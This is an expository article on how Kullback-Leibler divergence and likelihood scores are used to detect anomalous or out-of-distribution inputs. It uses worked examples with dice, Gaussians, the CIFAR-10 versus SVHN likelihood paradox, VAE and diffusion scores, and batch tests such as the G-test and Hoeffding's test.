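# Detecting anomalies with the Kullback-Leibler divergence: what the scores mean and how they fail

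## The detection task and the quantities it uses

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that deviate from some notion of normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, network operators to find intrusions, factories to find damaged products and hospitals to find signs of disease. Abnormal examples are usually scarce, and too varied for any collection to cover them all, so most methods fit a model to normal data alone and flag whatever departs from the model.

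When the model is a probability distribution, "departs" can have a precise meaning. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as any point x at which the density p(x) of normal data is at or below a threshold, with the threshold low enough that normal data rarely fall there. Except in a few cases, such as some laws of physics, nobody knows the true p, so a fitted model has to be used instead. A related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares whole distributions. It is named after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, and it is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

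### A liver scan with a tumour

*BMAD* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a set of benchmarks for medical images, includes a test of this task on computed tomography (CT) scans of the liver. The training set holds 1,542 slices of liver without lesions. The test set holds 1,493 slices, some healthy and some with tumours. A good detector gives higher anomaly scores to the slices with tumours.

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two tumour slices score 3 and 5 and two healthy slices score 1 and 4, the tumour slice scores higher in three of the four tumour-healthy pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

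On the liver slices, two detectors based on normalizing flows, which compute densities exactly, reached only 0.51 and 0.59. The best of the fifteen detectors reached 0.72. The test's design may explain part of the difficulty, because the training slices come from one collection of abdominal scans and the test slices, including the healthy ones, come from another. A detector may flag a healthy test slice because it comes from a different collection, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Bao and colleagues kept healthy tissue from the second collection out of training because a lesion deforms the liver around it.

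### Rarity, origin and importance

The liver test runs together three questions: whether an input is rare, whether it comes from another source, and whether it matters.

An unusual input can come from the same source as the normal data or from a different one. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which the normal data are pictures of cats. A picture of a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an improbable draw from the normal source, while a picture of a dog comes from a different source. Researchers call data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and data from a different source out-of-distribution (OOD). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input in a low-density region may still be in-distribution.

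By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input came from another source depend on a likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability under that source divided by its probability under the normal one. A model of normal data supplies only the denominator. Suppose an oddly shaped liver appears once in 10,000 normal scans and once in a million scans from another source. The shape is rare in normal scans, but it still favours the normal source by 100 to 1, before accounting for how common each source is.

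Importance is also a separate matter. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and gave them to an image classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent on the original images, 80.4 percent at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9 percent at a factor of 4. A detector that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard four correct predictions for each error it prevented. A perfect OOD detector would also accept all the original images, including the 6.3 percent that the classifier got wrong. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be judged by the errors it catches. That rule is sound when the detector monitors a classifier, but the liver test has no classifier, and importance there is a clinical judgement.

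The same gap shows up in brain scans. The review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that detection can degrade significantly when the healthy training set is demographically biased or when 3 percent of its scans are diseased. The bias causes false alarms because healthy anatomy that is uncommon in the training set gets a high score.

### New content and changed statistics

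Data from a different source can differ in content or appearance. Semantic novelty is a new kind of content, such as a dog among cats. Statistical novelty is a change in low-level properties, such as noise, contrast or texture, that leaves the content the same. A noisier scan of the same healthy liver is an example. Much of the literature uses the terms semantic shift and covariate shift for roughly the same distinction. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work aims to detect semantic shift, though some researchers want detectors to reject covariate shift too, because it often makes a model perform much worse.

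Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are in content. Ruff and colleagues note that an image of a dog whose fur resembles that of some cats can be closer in pixel distance to images of those cats than images of various cat breeds are to one another.

### A batch or a single input

A detector may have to judge one scan or a whole day's scans, and the two tasks need different evidence. One head is almost no evidence about whether a coin is fair, but ninety heads in a hundred flips show that it is biased, although no single flip is unusual. Ruff and colleagues call an unusual set like this a group anomaly, and give a cluster of related network attacks as an example.

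KL divergence compares two distributions, and estimating it takes a batch of many draws from the incoming source. A single input has only a probability or density under the model, so a score for one input does not measure the divergence between sources.

### Probability, density, log-likelihood and entropy

For discrete data, such as coin flips, a model gives each value a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. For continuous data, any exact value has probability zero, so the model gives each value a density instead, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Densities can exceed one, and they depend on the unit of measurement. A length uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 centimetres has density 2 per centimetre, so a stretch of 0.1 centimetres within that range has probability 0.2. In millimetres, the density is 0.2 per millimetre, but the same stretch still has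 probability 0.2.

The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the probability or density that a model assigns to it. Logarithms turn products into sums. For example, ten heads from a fair coin have probability 1/1,024 and log-likelihood 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93.

The entropy of a distribution is the average of minus the log probability (or log density) it assigns to its own draws. It measures how unpredictable the draws are. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325.

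### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL divergence from Q to P, written KL(Q||P), is the average of log q(x)/p(x) over draws from Q. It is the average advantage, in log-likelihood per draw, of the true source Q over the rival description P. Let Q be the coin with heads at 0.9 and P the fair coin:

KL(Q||P) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL(P||Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

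The results differ because the first calculation averages over flips from Q and the second over flips from P. The two coins' probabilities differ most for tails, by a factor of five. Tails make up a tenth of the flips from Q and half of those from P, so this difference has more weight in the second calculation.

The contrast is extreme when one coin is two-headed and the other is fair. The divergence from the two-headed coin to the fair coin is 0.693 nats, because heads has probability one half under the fair coin. The divergence from the fair coin to the two-headed coin is infinite, because the fair coin can land tails, which has probability zero under the two-headed coin.

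### What maximum likelihood penalises

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, picks the parameters that give the training data the highest average log-likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative models, shows that this is the same as minimising KL(data||model). The divergence is the average, over the data, of the log density of the data minus the log density of the model. Only the model's term changes during fitting, because the other is the negative entropy of the data, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) also set out in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*.

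For 100 coin flips with 90 heads, the average log-likelihood per flip is −0.325 under a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and −0.693 under a fair-coin model. The difference, 0.368, equals the KL(Q||P) computed above.

The direction of the divergence matters for detection. If the model gives zero probability to a region where data occur, KL(data||model) is infinite, so fitting pushes the model to cover all the data. Giving probability to regions where data never occur adds little to this divergence. If a model is perfect except that it gives 1 percent of its probability to images the true source never produces, KL(data||model) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(model||data), would be infinite, but maximum likelihood does not minimise it.

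This lightly penalised mistake is the troublesome one for a detector, because anomalies often lie where there are no training data. Training penalises probability in those regions only indirectly, because the total probability must equal one, and it does not determine where the stray 1 percent goes.

### How three families of model supply a density

**Normalizing flows** compute the density exactly. A flow maps each input x through an invertible function to a latent vector z of the same size, and training makes these vectors follow a simple prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The density comes from the change-of-variables formula, log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|, where the last term accounts for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around x. In one dimension, if x = 2z, the Gaussian density of 0.399 at z = 0 becomes 0.199 at x = 0, because the same probability covers twice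 the length. Each layer must be invertible and have a Jacobian determinant that is easy to compute. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) states that these constraints can limit what a flow can represent or increase the computation it needs in high dimensions.

**Variational autoencoders (VAEs)** give a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A VAE draws a latent vector z from a prior p(z), and a decoder network turns z into a distribution over inputs. The density of x is an integral over every possible z, which is intractable for all but simple decoders. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q(z|x) over the latent vectors that could have produced x. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the average log-likelihood of x given z, for z drawn from the encoder, minus KL(q(z|x)||p(z)).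 The ELBO is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly KL(q(z|x)||p(z|x)), the encoder's error. The two are equal only if the encoder matches the true distribution of z given x (*Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces*, 2025). With a log-likelihood of −100 and an encoder error of 5 nats, the ELBO is −105. A low ELBO can therefore mean an improbable input or a poor encoding of a probable one.

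**Diffusion models** also give a bound, and sometimes an approximate density. A fixed process adds Gaussian noise to an image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. The exact log-likelihood is intractable, so training again maximises an ELBO, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The fixed noising process replaces the encoder, so there are no encoder parameters to learn. Most of the bound is a sum of KL divergences, one per step, between the correct denoising step and the model's. The widely used training loss drops the weights from this sum, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, so an image's training loss is not its ELBO. An approximate density can come from the probability flow ODE, a differential equation that carries images to noise without randomness and matches the noising process's distribution at every noise level.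 The change-of-variables formula then applies, as in a flow, but the resulting density is typically only approximate.

Some medical detectors use a diffusion model without computing a likelihood. *Synomaly Noise and Multi-Stage Diffusion* (2024) describes one that trains on healthy images with artificial defects added, learns to remove the defects, and then produces anomaly-free versions of brain, liver and carotid artery scans. The difference between a scan and its cleaned version is a reconstruction error, which can reveal a tumour but is neither a density nor a bound on a density.

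## How likelihood relates to divergence

Suppose the model of normal data is a fair die, and the incoming batch is 600 rolls that all land on six. The batch is strong evidence that the die is loaded, but its log-likelihood under the model doesn't reflect this. The model assigns each roll probability 1/6 whatever its face, so every sequence of 600 rolls has the same log-likelihood, 600 × ln(1/6) ≈ −1,075 nats.

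The KL divergence does differ between the two dice. A fair die has a divergence of zero from the model, and a die that always lands on six has a divergence of ln 6, or 1.79 nats per roll. Entropy falls by the same amount, from ln 6 per roll for the fair die to zero for the die that always lands on six, because that die's rolls are perfectly predictable. The sum of divergence and entropy is therefore ln 6 per roll for both dice.

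The changes in entropy and divergence also cancel for a partly loaded die. If six comes up half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, the entropy is 1.50 nats and the divergence from the fair die is 0.29 nats, so the sum is again 1.79 nats.

### Likelihood as divergence plus entropy

The die is a special case of a general identity. Let Q be the source of the incoming data and P the model. For any single draw x,

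−log p(x) = log [q(x)/p(x)] − log q(x)

because the two log q(x) terms on the right cancel. Averaged over draws from Q, the first term on the right is KL(Q||P) and the second is the entropy of Q, written H(Q). So

average of −log p(x) over Q = KL(Q||P) + H(Q)

The left side is the cross-entropy. The identity holds for probabilities and for densities, as long as Q has a density and both terms are finite.

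The entropy term is constant during fitting, but a detector compares one source with another, and each source brings its own entropy.

Let D be the normal source. Average log-likelihood ranks the sources the wrong way round whenever KL(Q||P) + H(Q) is smaller than KL(D||P) + H(D). If the model is perfect, KL(D||P) is zero, and the condition becomes

KL(Q||P) < H(D) − H(Q)

The right-hand side must be positive, so this failure can occur only if the normal data has higher entropy than the incoming data. Swapping the two sources reverses this requirement, so with perfect models, a pair of sources can produce the wrong ranking in at most one direction.

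### A shrunken Gaussian

With the die, the two terms cancel and the likelihood is merely uninformative. With continuous data, the fall in entropy can outweigh the divergence. Let the model P be a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, N(0, I), and suppose it fits the normal data perfectly. Let the incoming source Q be N(0, 0.25 I), which has the same centre and half the standard deviation in every dimension. The divergence is

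KL(Q||P) = 100 × ½ × (0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 31.8 nats

Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by ln 2 in each dimension, or 69.3 nats in total. The table also includes a third source with twice the standard deviation of P.

| Source | Divergence from the source to P | Entropy of the source | Average negative log-likelihood under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, I), the normal data | 0 | 141.9 | 141.9 |
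| N(0, 0.25 I), shrunken | 31.8 | 72.6 | 104.4 |
| N(0, 4 I), stretched | 80.7 | 211.2 | 291.9 |

A detector that flags low likelihood would catch the stretched source but rank the shrunken source as more normal than the normal data, by 37.5 nats on average. The detector would work if it were trained on the shrunken source instead, because draws from the standard Gaussian would then average 222.6 nats of negative log-likelihood, compared with 72.6 for draws from the shrunken source.

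An input can have a high density and still be an implausible draw, because a Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, but in 100 dimensions there is very little volume near the centre. Draws from P lie about 10 from the centre, and draws from Q about 5. P almost never produces a point as close to the centre as Q's typical draws, although it gives such points a higher density than its own draws.

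### One input as a source

A detector often has only one input, and then there is no Q to average over. For discrete data, a single input's score is still a KL divergence. Imagine a source that produces the input x every time. This distribution is a point mass, and its entropy is zero. Its divergence from the model is

1 × log(1/p(x)) = −log p(x)

which is the negative log-likelihood of x.

Each score compares the model P with an unusual source, one that can produce only the observed outcome. Under a fair-die model, a six therefore scores ln 6 whether it came from a fair die or a loaded one. The average score over many draws from Q is KL(Q||P) + H(Q), so ordinary variety among the inputs counts as if it were divergence.

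In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) note that a lossless compressor built on a model P stores an input x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. No compressor can beat the entropy of the source on average, so KL(Q||P) is the average number of bits wasted per input when a code designed for P stores data from Q. For example, a code for a fair die stores 600 sixes in 1,551 bits. If the die is loaded to always land on six, essentially all of those bits are wasted, because a code for that die would need almost none. The same code also stores 600 rolls of a fair die in 1,551 bits, but wastes none, so file length alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

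The point-mass argument fails for densities. A continuous model gives probability zero to any exact value, so the divergence from a point mass to the model is infinite for every input. Replacing the point with a narrow interval shows that the infinity comes from the source's entropy. At the centre of a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the negative log density is 0.92. A uniform source on an interval of width 0.01 around the centre has a divergence of 5.52 nats from the Gaussian and an entropy of −4.61 nats, which sum to about 0.92. As the interval narrows, the entropy falls and the divergence grows, both without limit, while their sum stays near 0.92.

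A negative log density can also fall below zero, unlike a divergence. For example, a uniform density of 2 per centimetre gives −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The score still ranks inputs, but its size does not measure a distance from the model.

### House numbers and photographs

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting low-density inputs to neural networks. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this approach could fail badly on ordinary image sets. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for CIFAR-10 test images and for SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Images in both sets are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image has 3,072 values.

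They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. Pixel values are whole numbers and a flow gives a density, so they added a little random noise to each value to make the density behave more like the probability of a whole pixel value.

The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and the SVHN house-number images averaged 2.389. Over a whole image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, in favour of the dataset that the model was not trained on. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN set had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers did not cause the difference.

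The same thing happened with smaller greyscale images. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on its own test images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Models trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and on ImageNet, a large, varied collection of photographs, also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than their own data.

Nalisnick and colleagues checked several possible causes:

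- **Type of model.** A VAE and a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same reversal.
- **The volume term.** In the first Glow model, the change-of-variables term for stretching and squeezing space seemed to be responsible. A version in which this term is the same for every input still gave SVHN the higher likelihood.
- **Length of training.** SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.
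- **Chance in one model.** Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

The reversal occurs in only one direction. Glow trained on SVHN assigned CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, as a detector needs, and a model trained on MNIST did the same for FashionMNIST. Extreme cases fit the same pattern. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension and an image of random noise scored 15.773.

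In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently reported the same reversal in the same year. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh also found it with a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, measuring 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on SVHN, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. They measured 3.33 on CelebA, so unfamiliar images do not always receive higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

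*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports the failure as an AUROC of 0.026 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. This means that a random house number scored as more anomalous than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. When the two datasets were swapped, the AUROC was 0.997.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) note in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a CIFAR-10 model never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The shrunken Gaussian has the same property. Almost all of a model's samples fall in its typical set, where the log-likelihood is close to the model's average, which need not be where the density is highest.

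### The entropy explanation

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the reversal with the identity above. Photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied and complex than close-ups of digits, so CIFAR-10 should have the higher entropy. If the entropy gap is larger than the gap in divergence, SVHN gets the higher likelihood, which can happen even with a perfect model. The explanation also accounts for the one-way pattern, because only a model trained on the more complex set of a pair is tested on data with lower entropy. Uniform grey images, which have almost no entropy, also fit this explanation.

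Nalisnick and colleagues gave an earlier explanation that resembles the shrunken Gaussian. They found that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values but that SVHN varies less around them, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. They approximated the log-likelihood under the version of Glow with a constant volume term by a quadratic curve around the shared average. The approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. However, the approximation is crude, and variance is only a rough guide to entropy. For example, a source that switches between two very different images has a high variance but an entropy of at most ln 2.

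The identity concerns averages, and a detector can rank two averages wrongly while ranking most individual inputs correctly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend the argument to individual inputs. The inequality gives an upper bound of 1/k² on the probability that a random quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean.

Let Z be the log-likelihood of a random OOD input minus that of a random normal input, with mean μ and variance σ². When μ is positive, the detector ranks the pair correctly only if Z is negative, so Z must lie more than μ/σ standard deviations below its mean. The chance of a wrong ranking is therefore at least 1 − σ²/μ².

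In the Gaussian example, μ is 37.5 and σ² is 53.1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the detector ranks at least 96 percent of pairs wrongly, so its AUROC is at most 0.04. The true AUROC is far lower, because the inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

The argument holds only if the log-likelihoods vary little compared with the gap between their averages. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that this is possible and agrees with the published histograms, but they give no value of σ²/μ² for images. Kim and Yoon's AUROC of 0.026 shows directly that the failure affects individual inputs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

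Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure either term of the identity. They inferred CIFAR-10's higher entropy from how complex its images look, and left comparing the two terms to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

Published likelihoods can put a lower bound on a divergence. The entropy of SVHN is the same whichever model scores it, so the difference between two models' average scores on SVHN equals the difference between their divergences. SVHN averages 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a Glow model trained on SVHN. The divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats per image. This is a large divergence for a detector to find, but the likelihood alone does not reveal it.

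A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images, and the PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh averaged 3.12. A model's average score is an upper limit on the entropy of the data. If both figures count bits in the same way, the entropy is therefore at most 3.12 bits per dimension, and Glow's divergence from the CIFAR-10 distribution is at least 0.34. The entropy explanation depends on a lower limit for CIFAR-10's entropy, which these scores don't provide.

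Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also acknowledge that if no image could belong to both sets, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers probability zero, and their divergence from it would be infinite. Real models give them high likelihoods, so estimation error may be partly responsible for this.

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images alone, which must raise SVHN's entropy. They used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01.

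This is what the entropy explanation predicts, but noise also changes the divergence, and Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they could not control that term. In the Gaussian example, adding noise of variance 0.75 to the shrunken source turns it into N(0, I), which raises its entropy to 141.9 nats and reduces its divergence to zero. In real images, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and noise breaks that pattern, so it may well increase the divergence instead. The experiment shows that noise restores the right order, but it doesn't show which term is responsible.

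Another of Kim and Yoon's results suggests that the choice of model also matters. ResFlow, a different kind of flow, got the order right for FashionMNIST against MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.88, whereas Glow had reversed it. The comparison is imperfect because Kim and Yoon enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels, which can change the entropies.

The entropy explanation is best read as a proof that high likelihood need not mean low divergence, and as a plausible but unmeasured account of the image results. It also suggests using a likelihood ratio between two models as a remedy, because the entropy of the incoming data then cancels on average.

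### Four scores called KL divergence

Researchers use "KL score" for at least four quantities, and only some of them measure how far the incoming source is from the model.

The divergence from data to model, KL(Q||P), is the one in the identity. Computing it from the average log-likelihood requires subtracting the entropy of Q, which is unknown.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures how far a flow's latent vectors for a batch, taken together, diverge from the prior. Because a flow is invertible and invertible functions leave KL divergence unchanged, this equals the divergence from data to model.

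The advantage is that the prior is simple. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the latent vectors. For n dimensions, the divergence from this Gaussian to a standard Gaussian is

½ × (−log |Σ| + Tr Σ + μᵀμ − n)

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix and Tr Σ is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the shrunken source, with P's own coordinates as the latent space, this gives ½ × (138.6 + 25 + 0 − 100) = 31.8 nats, as before. The first term penalises vectors that are too tightly packed and the second penalises vectors that are too spread out, so the score catches both the shrunken and the stretched source.

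If the latent vectors are not Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on the divergence, as long as the batch is large enough to estimate μ and Σ. In a VAE the mapping is not invertible, so a large divergence between two data sources does not guarantee a large one between their latent vectors.

A VAE's encoder approximates the posterior, which is the distribution of latent vectors given one input. The ELBO subtracts this approximation's divergence from the prior, KL(q(z|x)||p(z)).

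In *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders*, Zimmerer, Isensee and colleagues (2019) compared the ELBO's KL term, its reconstruction term and the full ELBO as anomaly scores. In one test they trained on nine classes of FashionMNIST and tried to detect the tenth. In another they trained on brain scans of 1,000 healthy people and tried to find slices with tumours among scans of 250 patients. In most settings, reconstruction error alone did worse than the KL term or the full ELBO. It did better mainly when the model was severely constrained, for instance by a very small latent space.

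The posterior-to-prior score is above zero for normal data, even in a perfect model. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out, its average over a source equals the divergence from representations to prior plus the mutual information between inputs and latent vectors. The mutual information measures how much can be learned about an input from its latent vector, and it can reverse the ranking, much as entropy does for likelihood.

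For example, suppose a one-dimensional latent space has a standard Gaussian prior, and the encoder always returns a Gaussian with variance 0.25. If the encoder's means for normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the latent vectors of all normal inputs together match the prior exactly, yet their average posterior-to-prior score is 0.69 nats. If every input from a new source has an encoded mean of 0, each scores only 0.32 nats, although the latent vectors from that source have variance 0.25 and so diverge from the prior.

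*Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (2025) compares models by their average score on OOD inputs minus their average score on normal inputs, and treats a positive difference as desirable. In this example the difference is −0.37.

A related score comes from image reconstruction, where the posterior is a distribution over whole images given incomplete measurements. *KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a diffusion model trained on healthy CT scans as the prior and measures how far the posterior for a new scan diverges from it. The paper motivates the score with a one-dimensional Gaussian example in which the prior and the measurement noise both have variance 1, so a measurement y gives a divergence of y²/8 plus a constant of about 0.1. The score is lowest at the centre of the prior and rises with distance from it, so inputs crowded near the centre would again look normal.

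An anomaly that fills a small part of an image adds little to the divergence for the whole image. On CT scans with a small star-shaped artefact added, the whole-image divergence did not separate altered scans from normal ones. Splitting the divergence into contributions from small blocks distinguished the blocks with the artefact much better, though with some overlap.

Some scores use a classifier instead of a model of the inputs. The classifier gives each label a probability, and the score compares these probabilities with a fixed reference.

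One possible reference is the uniform distribution, which gives every label the same probability. The divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution equals the logarithm of the number of labels minus the entropy of the prediction. With three labels, a prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.70 nats, and an even split scores zero. A low score is suspicious here, because it means the classifier is unsure.

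A classifier can also be unsure about familiar images when several classes look alike. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues address this with KL matching in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). For each class, they average the classifier's predictions over all validation images it assigns to that class, and use the average as a template. The anomaly score of a new image is the smallest divergence from its prediction to any template. If one class's template has the probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, a new image with exactly this prediction scores zero, although a score based on confidence alone might flag it.

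With ImageNet as the normal data, KL matching had an average AUROC of 0.887 over six OOD sets, against 0.852 for the classifier's highest label probability. With Places365, a set of scenes, the figures were 0.858 and 0.760 over five sets. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless preferred a simpler score, the classifier's largest output before conversion to probabilities, which performed about as well and needed no templates. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that the computation KL matching requires grows with the square of the number of classes, which is manageable for 1,000 classes but prohibitive for tens of thousands.

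Label-based scores don't directly measure input density. If the classifier confidently assigns an unfamiliar object to a known class, the object can match that class's template and pass as normal.

| Score | What it compares | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to model | The incoming source and the fitted model | A batch, and a way to account for the entropy of the source | How far is this source from the model? |
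| Representations to prior | The latent vectors of many inputs, taken together, and the prior | A batch, and a model with a latent space | Do these inputs, as a group, fill the latent space as normal data should? |
| Posterior to prior | The distribution inferred from one input or measurement, and the prior | One input, and an encoder or a reconstruction method | How far does this input pull the inferred latent vector or image away from the prior? |
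| Predicted labels to a uniform distribution or class template | A classifier's label probabilities and a fixed reference | One input and a classifier, plus validation images for templates | Uniform: how sure is the classifier? Template: does the prediction look like its usual predictions for some class? |

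## Testing a batch of inputs

A model of a fair die assigns every roll the same likelihood, so no likelihood score can detect a die that always lands on six. Counting how often each face appears in a batch of rolls detects it easily, because a batch provides information about the source's own distribution, including its entropy, that a single input cannot.

### Counting outcomes

Suppose 600 rolls give 80 ones, 90 twos, 100 threes, 100 fours, 110 fives and 120 sixes. The observed frequencies are themselves a distribution, and its divergence from the fair-die model is

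KL(observed||model) = (80 ln 0.8 + 90 ln 0.9 + 110 ln 1.1 + 120 ln 1.2) / 600 = 5.03 / 600 = 0.0084 nats

Threes and fours contribute nothing, because their counts match the model exactly.

A positive divergence alone is little evidence that a die is unfair, since even a fair die almost never gives six equal counts. To allow for this, the G-test multiplies the divergence by twice the number of rolls, which gives G = 10.06 here, and compares the result with the values expected by chance. If the model is right and the batch is large, G roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables. The number of squares in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, is one less than the number of categories. With five degrees of freedom, the average is 5 and only 5 percent of values exceed 11.07. The G for these 600 rolls is below that cutoff,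 and a fair die would produce one at least this large about 7 percent of the time.

If 1,200 rolls showed the same proportions, the divergence would still be 0.0084 nats, but G would be 20.1, which a fair die reaches about once in 800 batches. The divergence estimates how far the die is from fair, while G measures the strength of the evidence that it is unfair.

The figure of 5.03 nats is also the log-likelihood of the rolls under a die with exactly the observed frequencies, minus their log-likelihood under a fair die. The G-test is therefore a likelihood ratio test whose numerator uses probabilities estimated from the batch itself.

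### Hoeffding's test

This test flags a batch when KL(observed||model) exceeds a threshold. Wassily Hoeffding studied its general form in the 1960s. In *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence*, Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues (2009) derive it for a case typical of anomaly detection, where the distribution of normal data is known but the alternative could be anything. The average log-likelihood ratio between an alternative and the model, taken over the batch, is largest when the alternative matches the observed frequencies, and that largest value is KL(observed||model).

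For a finite set of outcomes, Hoeffding proved that the test is optimal in the limit of large batches. Among tests whose probability of a false alarm shrinks at a required exponential rate as the batch grows, Hoeffding's makes the probability of a miss shrink fastest (*Robust Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Universal Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Distributions*, 2017).

The exponential rate gives a poor estimate of the false alarm probability for a batch of ordinary size. For the 600 rolls, it implies a probability of about e^−5.03, or 0.7 percent, while the chi-squared approximation gives 7 percent. Unnikrishnan and colleagues simulated a source with 20 equally likely outcomes and also found the chi-squared approximation far more accurate.

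The test also assumes that the model is exactly right. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) shows that an error in the model always worsens the best available trade-off between false alarms and misses in Hoeffding's test. A likelihood-ratio test against a specific alternative can sometimes remain optimal despite such an error. In large batches, even a small error can cause false alarms. If the normal source is 0.001 nats from the model, 20,000 draws add about 40 to the expected value of G, and a six-category test flags nearly every normal batch.

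### Too many categories

With N categories and n draws, KL(observed||model) averages about (N − 1)/(2n) even when the model is right, and its variance is about (N − 1)/(2n²). For 600 rolls of a fair die, the average is 0.0042 nats and the standard deviation is 0.0026. Both increase with the number of categories. Unnikrishnan and colleagues point out that a higher threshold can compensate for the average but not so easily for the variance.

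These formulas require many draws per category, and with too few draws the test can fail completely. Suppose a model gives equal probability to a million categories. A batch of 600 draws will usually contain 600 different values, in which case KL(observed||model) is ln(1,000,000/600), or 7.42 nats. Now suppose the source uses only half of the categories. Its true divergence from the model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but a batch of 600 draws from it will also usually contain 600 different values and give the same test statistic of 7.42 nats.

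Images take this to the extreme. There are about 10^7,398 possible images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so no image in a batch is likely to repeat. Each one then has an observed frequency of 1/n, and

KL(observed||model) = average negative log-likelihood − ln n

For a fixed batch size, ln n is constant, so Hoeffding's test ranks image batches by their average likelihood. The entropy of the source can reverse this ranking.

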